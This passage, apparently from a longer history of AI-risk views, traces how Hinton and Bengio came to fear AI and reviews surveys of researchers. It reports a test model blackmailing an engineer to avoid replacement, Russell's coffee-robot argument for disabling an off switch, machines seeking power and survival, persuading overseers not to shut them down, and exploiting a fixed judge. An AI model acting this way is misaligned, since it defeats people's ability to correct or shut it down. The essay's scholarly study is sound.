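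Researchers are still working on the hardware. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) reviews neural computing in molecules, living cells, light and fluids, and finds that success depends on designing the learning rule and the material together. If somebody found a learning rule for such hardware that scaled as well as backpropagation, Hinton's third premise would be much weaker. His first would still hold, because the new machines couldn't exchange weights.

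### From more intelligent to dangerous

The three premises concern how much a machine can learn, and they don't imply that it would want to harm anyone. Hinton didn't claim that they did in his earliest public version of the argument. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) reproduces the summary of his May 2023 Cambridge lecture, which ends with the prediction that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". Hinton repeated much of this text in the abstract of his later lecture and added that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control.

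By July 2025 Hinton no longer said "if". According to Jin and Qian (2025), *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI agents "will want to do two things": survive and achieve the goals people give them.

He explained why in an interview the same month, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He argued that an agent that sets its own subgoals will seek power and survival because they help with almost any goal, which is essentially Omohundro's argument. Hinton started to call the wish to survive an instinct, then corrected himself, because the machine would work it out by reasoning. The argument would apply equally to a mortal machine, so Hinton's research on hardware gives no special support to the step from intelligence to danger.

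He had offered a second reason in February 2024, in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, describes Hinton's fear that superintelligent systems will compete for resources and the most aggressive ones will win. This is hard to reconcile with Hinton's remark, in the abstract for the lecture, that machines should be less prone to war because they did not evolve. He could answer that they start out peaceful and competition changes them. In that case the danger depends on whether people let rival systems compete for computing power, which governments and companies could try to prevent.

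Hinton has also pointed to a test in which a language model in a simulated company discovered that it might be replaced and threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. Nobody had trained it to do this. The test's designers had supplied both the motive and the secret, and the model may have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened character resorts to blackmail. Even if it was, the engineer would face the same threat.

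In the July 2025 interview, Nicholas Thompson put to Hinton LeCun's view that a machine would have bad intentions only if designers built them in. Hinton again replied that the subgoals arise without anyone adding them. The two men disagree about whether designers can build in reliable limits. At Queen's, Hinton argued that a person standing by an off switch wouldn't be enough, because a very persuasive machine could talk that person out of using it. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at about 20 per cent, but called such numbers "just gut feelings".

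### Machines that care

Since 2025 Hinton has been less interested in humans keeping control of AI. Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), an AFP report, quotes him telling a conference in Geneva that there are "very few models" of far more intelligent things leaving less intelligent ones free. The one exception he has found is a mother and her baby, because she can't bear to ignore its crying. He therefore proposes building AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child, and that would police any other AI that didn't. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reported that he thinks humanity would be "toast" without such a safeguard.

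Zhao recounts Hinton's answer to the worry that a superintelligent machine would rewrite itself to stop caring. Hinton said most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instincts if they could, because they know the child would suffer. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 result about agents that keep their present goals supports him. It also makes the first attempt very important, because a machine that cared about slightly the wrong thing would be just as unwilling to change. Hinton has no method for getting it right, and at Queen's he admitted that his proposal "is not very good".

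## What Hinton and Bengio said before and after 2023

Hinton was already using the example of a mother and her baby in 2015, eight years before he began to warn the public about AI. That year he gave the keynote lecture at a meeting on machine learning at the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom also spoke. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian, who was there to profile Bostrom for The New Yorker, found the two men talking as the meeting wound down. His profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), also known as "The Doomsday Invention", is a good check on Hinton's later memories because Hinton had no change of mind to explain at the time.

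### A conversation in 2015

Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He said he was in "the camp that is hopeless", meaning he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. He thought agencies like the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

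Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking if a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biology, but that otherwise less intelligent things didn't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton later told Ben Lazarus of the Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". The 2015 conversation supports this, but it also shows that he knew about the threat. He gave a reporter one of the main reasons to expect trouble, and apparently didn't pursue it because he thought the trouble was more than half a century away.

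Misuse had worried Hinton for much longer. According to Lazarus, he loathed autonomous weapons and had left a job in the United States because of who was funding AI research. Machines turning on their makers had not bothered him. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, reports that when Hinton saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the world-destroying computer was a neural network, because the film made his unfashionable technology look promising.

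### March to May 2023

The LessWrong post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* reproduces what Hinton told several interviewers that spring. He gave both his new forecast for human-level AI and the one he used to hold:

| Date | Forecast | What he said he used to think |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No sooner than 2070 | |
| 25 March 2023 | 20 years or less, possibly 5 | 20 to 50 years |
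| 1 May 2023 | Much sooner than before | 30 to 50 years "or even longer" |
| 3 May 2023 | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | |

His memory was fairly accurate. In 2023, the year 2070 was 47 years away, which fits his May recollection well and is near the far end of his March one. He was answering slightly different questions, about general-purpose AI in March and machines smarter than people in May, but he had clearly cut his estimate by decades.

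Hinton was much more alarmed in May 2023 than in March. When CBS asked him in March whether he shared the concern that AI could be massively dangerous, he said "I do a bit", and moved on to political systems and Vladimir Putin. He put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity "somewhere between 1% and 100%". Five weeks later he told CNN that he wanted to blow the whistle, and that a much smarter machine would find ways around any restrictions and manipulate people into doing what it wanted.

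Hinton may have changed his mind in those five weeks, or he may have understated his worries in the March interview because he still worked for Google. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and he told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving.

### A whale, a drug and some yellow paint

Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, MIT Sloan reported from a conference that May. Several things changed his mind. He told Lazarus that he was shocked when PaLM, a large language model built by Google, explained why a joke was funny. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* adds that his research on mortal computation led him to realise that neural networks share information far better than people do.

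Google announced PaLM in April 2022 and published some of its explanations of jokes. In one joke, Google hires an eloquent whale for its TPU chip team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM's explanation was that "pod" can mean a group of whales or a group of TPUs. This is a fair test of language, because explaining the joke requires finding two meanings of a word and recognizing that the speaker is pretending to confuse them. But Google picked the examples, so they don't show how often PaLM got a joke wrong.

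Hinton ran a similar test on ChatGPT. He had been amusing himself with one-line replies to an interview request from Fox News, and he asked the chatbot to explain "Fox News is an oxy moron." According to Rothman, it said he was implying that Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin, which astonished him.

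In early May Hinton described a puzzle he had given to GPT-4. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. Most people would have painted them white, but the answer works, and Hinton had not expected a language model to find it. He guessed that such models reasoned like a person with an IQ of 80 or 90. He quoted a friend who compared the situation to genetic engineers raising the IQ of grizzly bears to 65, teaching them English, and now hoping to reach 210.

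These are anecdotes, and measuring what GPT-4 could do would take hundreds of such puzzles. They are still good evidence of why Hinton changed his mind, because they are what he saw.

Sources differ on when Hinton changed his mind. The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023 that his view had shifted the year before, which fits the release of PaLM. A few days later he said he had changed his mind completely "over the last few months". As late as December 2022 he published a paper in favour of mortal hardware, which gives up the advantages of digital computers that he later found frightening. PaLM's ability to explain jokes probably unsettled him in 2022, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and further thought about mortal hardware probably then convinced him. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, though the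 change seems to have taken between a few months and a year.

Hinton's reason for expecting a more intelligent machine to be dangerous had hardly changed since 2015. The Decoder (2023) quotes him as saying that he knew of no examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things", which is almost word for word what he had told Khatchadourian.

### Whether Hinton credits anyone

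In the interviews that the LessWrong post collects, Hinton doesn't name Bostrom or Yudkowsky, or say that he learned about the risk from people who saw it earlier. He told the New York Times that "a few people" had believed machines could soon become smarter than us, but didn't name them. In June 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he had been slow to recognise the risk and that others had seen it 20 years earlier. That would be around 2005, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the few people writing about it.

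Hinton's contact with Bostrom is certain, however, because a journalist watched them discuss the subject. In May 2023 Hinton also argued that a machine able to set its own subgoals will soon realise that "getting more control is a very good sub-goal". This is the idea of instrumental convergence, though he didn't use the term. The New Yorker had explained Bostrom's version of it in an article that also quoted Hinton, so he had probably read about it there.

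Hinton could also have worked out the idea himself. He didn't use any of Bostrom's vocabulary, and his first example came from biology, where getting more energy is nearly always useful. The idea is simple enough to reinvent, and he had eight years to do so or to forget where he had heard it. There is good evidence that Hinton had met Bostrom's argument by 2015 but little evidence that Bostrom persuaded him, and if he did, the argument took a very long time to have any effect.

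Colleagues may also have influenced Hinton. Ilya Sutskever, his former student and his partner in the company Hinton sold to Google, was working on how to control superintelligence by July 2023. Hinton doesn't seem to have credited him with the change of mind either. He distanced himself from Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out in 2020 after she criticised large language models. He told CNN that her concerns were "rather different" from his and not as existentially serious.

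### Bengio before ChatGPT

Bengio, like Hinton, signed the open letter on beneficial AI in January 2015. LeCun signed it too, so Bengio's signature is weak evidence of what he feared. In a January 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review, Bengio complained that some people greatly overestimated how much progress the field had made. The next year he accepted the Montreal grant for safety research.

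In 2019 Bengio read a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that machines with fixed objectives will become dangerous as they become more capable. That autumn he took part in a long public argument on the subject, the best record of what he thought before ChatGPT. It began on 26 September, when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Russell, Bengio and others replied on Facebook, and a LessWrong member saved the conversation in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

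### The coffee robot

Russell offered a small mathematical model. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, then

leaving the person alone is worth 1 − p

pressing the button is worth 1

The robot should press the button however small p is. Nobody has given it hatred, love of power or an instinct for survival, so Russell thought it was irrelevant to say that engineers wouldn't build those in.

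Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button gets the robot stopped with probability q, pressing is worth 1 − q, and the robot should press it only when q is smaller than p, the chance of being switched off if it doesn't. With a 1 per cent chance of being switched off and a 20 per cent chance of retaliation, it should leave the person alone. Zador compared the killer robot to somebody who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but which few people would choose. This is a good objection to the idea that any robot would attack people to make sure it gets the coffee. It is less reassuring about very capable machines, because q shrinks as a machine gets better at avoiding retaliation.

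LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He argued that designers would put safeguards in the objective and add more when something went wrong, just as governments use laws to restrain companies. If that failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He also thought the discussion was premature, and wrote that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous intelligent machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) put that line at the top of its report.

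LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook must therefore have given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun considered this a success because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it. They disagreed mainly about whether people will always get the chance to make such a correction.

### Bengio as referee

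Bengio mostly mediated. He summarised both sides and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. This framing is helpful because a 0.1 per cent chance of everyone alive in 2019 dying amounts to nearly 8 million expected deaths.

His view lay somewhere in between. He wasn't sure people could give machines the right values, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they eventually would. He liked Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about their objectives. He was more worried about people, and asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. As for machines that could outwit us, he wrote that "it is not for tomorrow such machines will exist".

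Bengio also drew on his experience of training networks. He had suggested that future machines might foil people's attempts to set their objectives, and LeCun replied that people could then build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives for them. LeCun compared these systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a method Bengio had helped to invent, in which one network produces images and the discriminator judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If you freeze the discriminator and keep training the other network, that network ends up producing the same thing over and over because the discriminator happens to rate it as real. An AI whose objective came from a fixed judge might similarly learn to exploit whatever the judge fails to detect, which is close to reward hacking.

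The LessWrong post *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* concludes that nobody in the debate significantly changed their mind. Bengio's later account is consistent with this.

### The essay of August 2023

In August 2023, Bengio published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, in which he wrote that he had seen his work as a pure pursuit of knowledge since starting his research career in 1986. Russell's preprint made him more aware that humanity might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually but hadn't "fully digested" what it meant for him or his career. He continued to believe that AI research was good for the world on balance, that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that it was fine for other people to study safety.

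When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than disappointed. He had not expected a machine to master language so soon, and with GPT-4 he saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2". He suspected that OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and more or better data.

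GPT-4's abilities affected Bengio more than they would have affected most people, because he had spent years studying system 2, or deliberate reasoning, and had argued in his papers that networks still lacked some of its ingredients. For over two years he had also been working on a new way to train large networks that might supply them. If GPT-4 had come this far without those ingredients, and he was close to finding them, human-level AI could arrive soon. He cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years from 2023, or between 2028 and 2043, with 90 per cent confidence.

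Bengio cited Hinton's May 2023 Cambridge lecture on how fast digital machines can share what they learn. He concluded from this that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become superhuman. He also described how he came to sign the open letter that called for a six-month pause.

Bengio told these last two steps out of order. The letter appeared on 22 March, two months before Hinton's lecture. Bengio also published another essay, "How Rogue AIs May Arise", a few days before the lecture. The lecture may have strengthened his case, but he had already expressed his concern in public.

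Bengio described his decision to sign the open letter, then wrote that he "started reading more about AI safety" and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. By his account, then, the safety literature gave him a more definite view of a problem that already worried him.

Bengio's recollections match the 2019 record well, with one exception. In 2023 he wrote that it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous, or that some code shouldn't be in everybody's hands. Yet in 2019 he had asked what would stop one reckless person from unleashing a dangerous AI. He may not have connected this question with publishing code, but he had come very close to doing so. Both he and Hinton later made themselves sound a little more innocent than they had been, perhaps because people like to make the contrast clear when they describe a change of mind.

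### Where the argument came from and what gave it weight

Bengio had known the argument for about three years before it changed what he did, and Hinton had known a version of it for seven or eight. The performance of language models, together with the two men's own research, later made it seem urgent to them.

Bengio's argument drew partly on people outside mainstream AI. His most important source was Russell, and he ended his essay with Russell's old question, "What if we succeed?" By 2015, according to the New Yorker, Russell was one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in the field. In the 2019 exchange, Russell credited the objection about instrumental goals to "Omohundro and others", so Bengio could see that it hadn't started with Russell.

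Yudkowsky's influence on Bengio is much weaker. The essay mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom. Omohundro was a computer scientist who had worked on neural networks, and Russell had been asking about control since the 1990s. If Yudkowsky had never written anything, Bengio would probably still have read a book by Russell that warned about machines with the wrong objectives, though perhaps a less developed one.

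There may have been a more direct route through David Krueger, the former student who had run safety meetups at Bengio's institute. Krueger is one of 15 people Bengio thanked in the essay, and he has posted comments on LessWrong, so he was familiar with the rationalists. But Bengio doesn't say in the acknowledgment what Krueger contributed, and it may only have been comments on a draft. Bengio also credited Allan Dafoe, who had led research on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, with a point about caution that Bengio used to defend a decision he had already made. The point was that before nuclear power existed, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions.

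Hinton and Bengio became worried after seeing what AI programs could do, which no rationalist essay could have shown them. Hinton saw that a program could get his joke, and Bengio saw that GPT-4 could reason without the ingredients he had thought it needed. But seeing this wouldn't have been enough without the argument about the problem of control. Someone who had never considered that problem might simply have been delighted by GPT-4, as many of their colleagues were.

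### Regret, fame, age and friendship

Some critics attribute the two men's warnings to their personal circumstances, most simply to guilt. In the headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, Fortune reported that Hinton regretted his life's work (Prakash, 2023). The New York Times had reported more carefully that a part of him did. By November, Hinton was telling people that he had no regrets, and he sent one journalist a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". The BBC similarly reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denied ever having said so.

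Regret would be a poor explanation of Hinton and Bengio's concern, since a scientist has to think his work is dangerous before he can regret it. Bengio argued that his emotions had instead helped him look away from the danger for years, because people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to accept that their research might be greatly destructive. He also wrote that his 20-month-old grandchild was very present in his thoughts. This may explain why he finally faced the problem, but not why he did so in 2023, because the child was already about a year old when ChatGPT came out.

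Critics who see attention-seeking behind the warnings mainly accuse Hinton. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, called his interviews a "redemption tour" in May 2023 and complained that he hadn't supported Gebru when doing so could have hurt him. That is a fair criticism of his record as a colleague, but it is weaker as an explanation of his beliefs. He already had the Turing Award and a share of the $44 million that Google paid for his company, and a commenter on the LessWrong collection was disappointed to hear that he planned to spend his time on Netflix, his children and the forward-forward algorithm. He has given many interviews since then, though, so he may have come to enjoy the role.

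Age and temperament probably had some effect on how Hinton talks. He was 75 when he left Google, and the first reason he gave was that he was no longer as good at technical work. He called himself "mildly depressed" and said mildly depressed people usually judge risks correctly. *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) reports that in January 2024 he told students in Chicago he had timed his life perfectly, because he was going to "die before the end". But Bengio was 59 and still running a large laboratory when he reached much the same view.

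Hinton and Bengio may well have reinforced each other's fears and borrowed each other's numbers, but the dates don't suggest that either simply copied the other. They had worked together for decades, and both settled on a range of 5 to 20 years, Hinton in May and Bengio by August, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But Hinton had little confidence in the range, while Bengio was 90 per cent confident in it. They also disagreed about what to do. Bengio signed the pause letter in March, before Hinton had raised the alarm, and Hinton refused to sign because he thought China wouldn't stop. LeCun was just as close to both of them and remained unconvinced, so friendship alone was not enough to change someone's mind.

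In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus wrote that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake, and brave to speak out. If Marcus is right about the science, Hinton became worried partly because he overestimated what the chatbots understood. The three years of progress since then have made it harder to argue that he did.

Bengio's later career is better evidence of his sincerity than his interviews. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It could also estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. The design follows from his conclusion in 2023 that nobody can make an agent controllable. It also lets him continue his older research on reasoning, so he didn't have to give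 up everything he cared about. LawZero's first donors included Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, who had also funded safety research ten years earlier. Their donations to LawZero can't explain why he signed the letter in March 2023, but by 2025 he was working closely with the network that the rationalists had helped to build.

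## Surveys and interviews of many researchers

Hinton and Bengio became news because changes of mind like theirs were unusual, so their stories can't show what most researchers thought. Surveys and long series of interviews are a better guide to that, though it is hard to tell from them why researchers held those views. A LessWrong member carried out one of the first such studies.

### Academic opinion before deep learning took off

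Alexander Kruel's questions to Legg and Orseau were part of an interview series that ran from 2011 to 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. He published answers from 36 people, most of them computer scientists. He wrote to anyone with a strong reputation, anyone he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and anyone LessWrong readers suggested.

Kruel reported in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that most of the researchers he wrote to had not yet replied, and that a few had answered but didn't want him to publish their answers. Marvin Minsky, the first person he wrote to, never replied.

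In Kruel's question about extinction, "badly done AI" meant AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* lists some of the answers. Brandon Rohrer said less than 1 per cent and Tim Finin said 0.001. Pat Hayes, who had helped to describe the frame problem, said "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." At the other extreme, Donald Loveland, a retired expert on automated theorem proving, said 95 per cent "ultimately". He expected artificial minds to replace people through a kind of evolution, though not this century.

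The table groups 20 of the respondents, including Legg, Orseau and Schmidhuber, by what their answers suggest they knew about the Singularity Institute and what they said about extinction. "Serious danger" covers anyone who gave a high figure, expected machines to displace humanity or called some designs very dangerous.

| Knowledge of the Singularity Institute | People | Serious danger | Extinction unlikely | No clear estimate |
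|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it, or used its terms unprompted | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Looked at LessWrong for the interview | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No sign of knowing it | 13 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

These numbers are far too small for percentages, and the count in the bottom row is too high because it includes Orseau, who knew the literature but didn't mention the institute. Still, knowing the institute's arguments didn't guarantee agreement. Richard Loosemore, who worked on human-like AI, accused the institute of a "monomaniacal dedication" to designs that made safety impossible to prove. An anonymous expert told Kruel that the people at the institute were thoughtful and highly intelligent but naive about the nature of thinking.

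The two people in the bottom row who saw a serious danger are Loveland and Michael Dyer, who considered it certain that humans would lose their dominance. Neither gave any sign of having learned this from rationalists, and direct experience is an unlikely source because neural networks could do very little at the time. Both argued from evolution, as Samuel Butler had in the nineteenth century. Peter Gacs, a mathematician and computer scientist, put the chance of extinction near 1 per cent. Almost forty years earlier, he had invented a parable about machines taking power. In it, American and Soviet computers each advise their government to start a nuclear war by bombing its own headquarters. The Americans refuse, the Soviets obey and win, and machines rule from then on. When Gacs glanced at LessWrong, he thought its ideas came from Ray Kurzweil.

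Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, is the hardest to classify, because he would count as concerned in a survey about research priorities but not in one about extinction. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do about 80 per cent of human jobs by 2050, and a 90 per cent chance that such an AI would become vastly superhuman within five years. He called LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and wanted safety work to start immediately and grow. But he put the chance of extinction this century at 0.01 per cent, and worried more about terrorists with nuclear weapons.

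Many of the others mainly doubted that advanced AI would come soon. David Plaisted said he had long had questions like Kruel's and was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but the problems in AI seemed so difficult that he wasn't worried. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Paul Cohen said that a machine able to understand what it read would become far more productive than people within months, but that building one was "still well beyond our grasp". Fast progress could remove an objection like this, as it did for Hinton and Bengio.

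Other objections didn't depend on timing. Pei Wang compared demanding proof that an AI will be friendly to demanding that parents prove their baby will be ethical before they have it. He thought people would have to educate an AI to be friendly, because its behaviour would depend as much on its experience as on its design. William Uther saw AI as a tool and thought an off switch would usually be enough. He expected mishaps like the sorcerer's apprentice's, but was less worried by them because the machine wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. Readers replied that this kind of unintended harm was the danger they had in mind.

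Kruel's questions had obvious faults, and he wanted to raise awareness of the risk as well as measure it. He defended the questions in LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, saying he had twice asked readers to improve them and changed them both times. One reader, evidently Christiano, warned that the wording might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. The interviews may have raised at least one person's awareness, since Kruel said a professor had told him the subject was important and that he would now research it. But IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, says in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that the answers of Kristinn Thorisson and John Laird helped to dispel concerns.

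Kruel's respondents also expected powerful AI much sooner than the wider field did. Twenty of them gave complete forecasts for AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and their median date for a 50 per cent chance of it was 2035. In 2016, a much larger group of machine learning researchers gave a date of about 2061 for a somewhat more demanding kind of AI. Kruel probably heard disproportionately from people who believed in general-purpose AI, so academics as a whole may have been even less worried than the people he interviewed.

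### The AI Impacts surveys

In May 2015 Scott Alexander published a list of prominent AI researchers' opinions on the risk from advanced AI. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quoted his rule of including only the most prestigious researchers. Such a list was a good way to refute the claim that nobody serious was worried, but it can't show what share of researchers were worried.

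AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, tried to measure that share by surveying everyone who had recently published at major machine learning conferences. It asked them to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad", and gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad effect.

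| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent for seven years, although ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. Support for safety research had already risen by the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. If progress in AI had alarmed most researchers the way it alarmed Bengio, the 5 per cent should have risen too. Perhaps many became more like Nilsson, who favoured safety research without expecting a catastrophe. Or 5 per cent may be what people write when they think something is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

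Inconsistencies in the answers are good evidence that they were rough. In 2023 AI Impacts asked one random group of respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked another group how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second possibility is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. The forecasts of timing were also sensitive to wording. Respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

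IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5 per cent an "average estimate". It was the median, so half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or less. The mean was higher, between 14 and 19 per cent depending on the wording of the question, because a minority gave very high figures.

About 38 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as the rest, and x is the true share of worried researchers, then

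2x / (2x + 1 − x) = 0.38

and x is about 23 per cent. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying people to take part and saying little about the topic in its invitations. That should have worked better than Kruel's emails, which mentioned both LessWrong and AI risk, but nobody knows what the other 85 per cent would have said.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement had influenced the questions, because AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of the movement. Grace replied that at least one survey ought to find out whether AI researchers believe the risk is a concern. I think the funding is a good reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't explain the answers, and a biased question is unlikely to produce the same median three times while opinion on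 safety research changes.

Sceptics can also choose questions that suit their view. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that experts didn't see superintelligence as a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that the same results could have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that a catastrophe more than 25 years away is still worth preventing.

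The AI Impacts surveys come closest to measuring influence with a question about a passage by Russell on machines with the wrong objectives. In 2016, 39 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. The figure rose to 58 per cent in 2022 and was 54 per cent in 2023. More researchers had come to accept the argument, but the surveys didn't record where they had first met it or whether they had found it convincing before reading the passage.

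### Conversations and readings

In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented arguments that an advanced AI might pursue the wrong goal and might resist correction, and asked the researchers for their reactions. The interviews could reveal much more than a survey because researchers who rejected an argument had to explain why.

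Gates wrote to the interviewees again five or six months later. Of those who answered, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT wasn't out yet, so it can't have caused either change. These are the best figures available on whether hearing the arguments can change a working researcher's views. But a lasting effect could be small, and people may exaggerate it to please somebody who has given them an hour of attention. Gates also had no comparison group of similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed, and some interviewees may have become more concerned that year anyway as language models improved.

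Gates was trying to inform people as well as study them. Gates (2022) described the interviews in a talk, *Risks from Advanced AI June 2022*, which began with 23 minutes on recent AI and its risks. Gates invited others to give their own versions of that introduction and said they didn't need to credit anyone.

Later in 2022 Gates and Collin Burns, a doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley, asked 28 researchers to rate some introductions to AI safety. The researchers scored each one for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The combined scores gave this order:

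| Rank | Introduction | Writer or speaker's background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More Is Different for AI", Steinhardt, 2022 | Machine learning |
| 2 | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", Gates, 2022 | Cognitive science |
| 3 | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns", Sam Bowman, 2022 | Machine learning |
| 4 | "Frequent Arguments About Alignment", Schulman, 2021 | Machine learning |
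| 5 | "Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell, 2014 | AI |
| 6 | "Current Work in AI Alignment", Christiano, 2019 | Theoretical computer science and machine learning |
| 7 | "Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning", Cotra, 2021 | Research for a grantmaker |
| 8 | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | Philosophy |

Pieces by machine learning researchers mostly did better than the others, and technical pieces did better than philosophical ones. The pattern isn't perfect, since Gates's own talk came second, and with 28 raters, a few different people could have changed the ranking. The list included nothing by Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so the study can't show how machine learning researchers would have rated the best-known rationalist writing. However, the low scores for Cotra and Carlsmith suggest that Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter wouldn't have done well.

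The favourites also showed rationalist influence. Steinhardt's essays, which came first, defended the philosophers' way of thinking about AI, which he had encountered in arguments with MIRI. Schulman published his piece on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. Russell's comment for Edge credited Omohundro. Someone who became concerned after reading all three could correctly say that machine learning researchers had persuaded them, without knowing how much those researchers had taken from elsewhere.

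A high rating doesn't show that an article changed the reader's mind, because people tend to like articles they already agree with, and agreement was one of the three scores. An article that most readers disliked could also have fully persuaded a few of them, and a small field can grow from a few people. Christiano was writing for LessWrong as an undergraduate, when most of his future colleagues would probably have hated it.

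### How many had heard of the arguments

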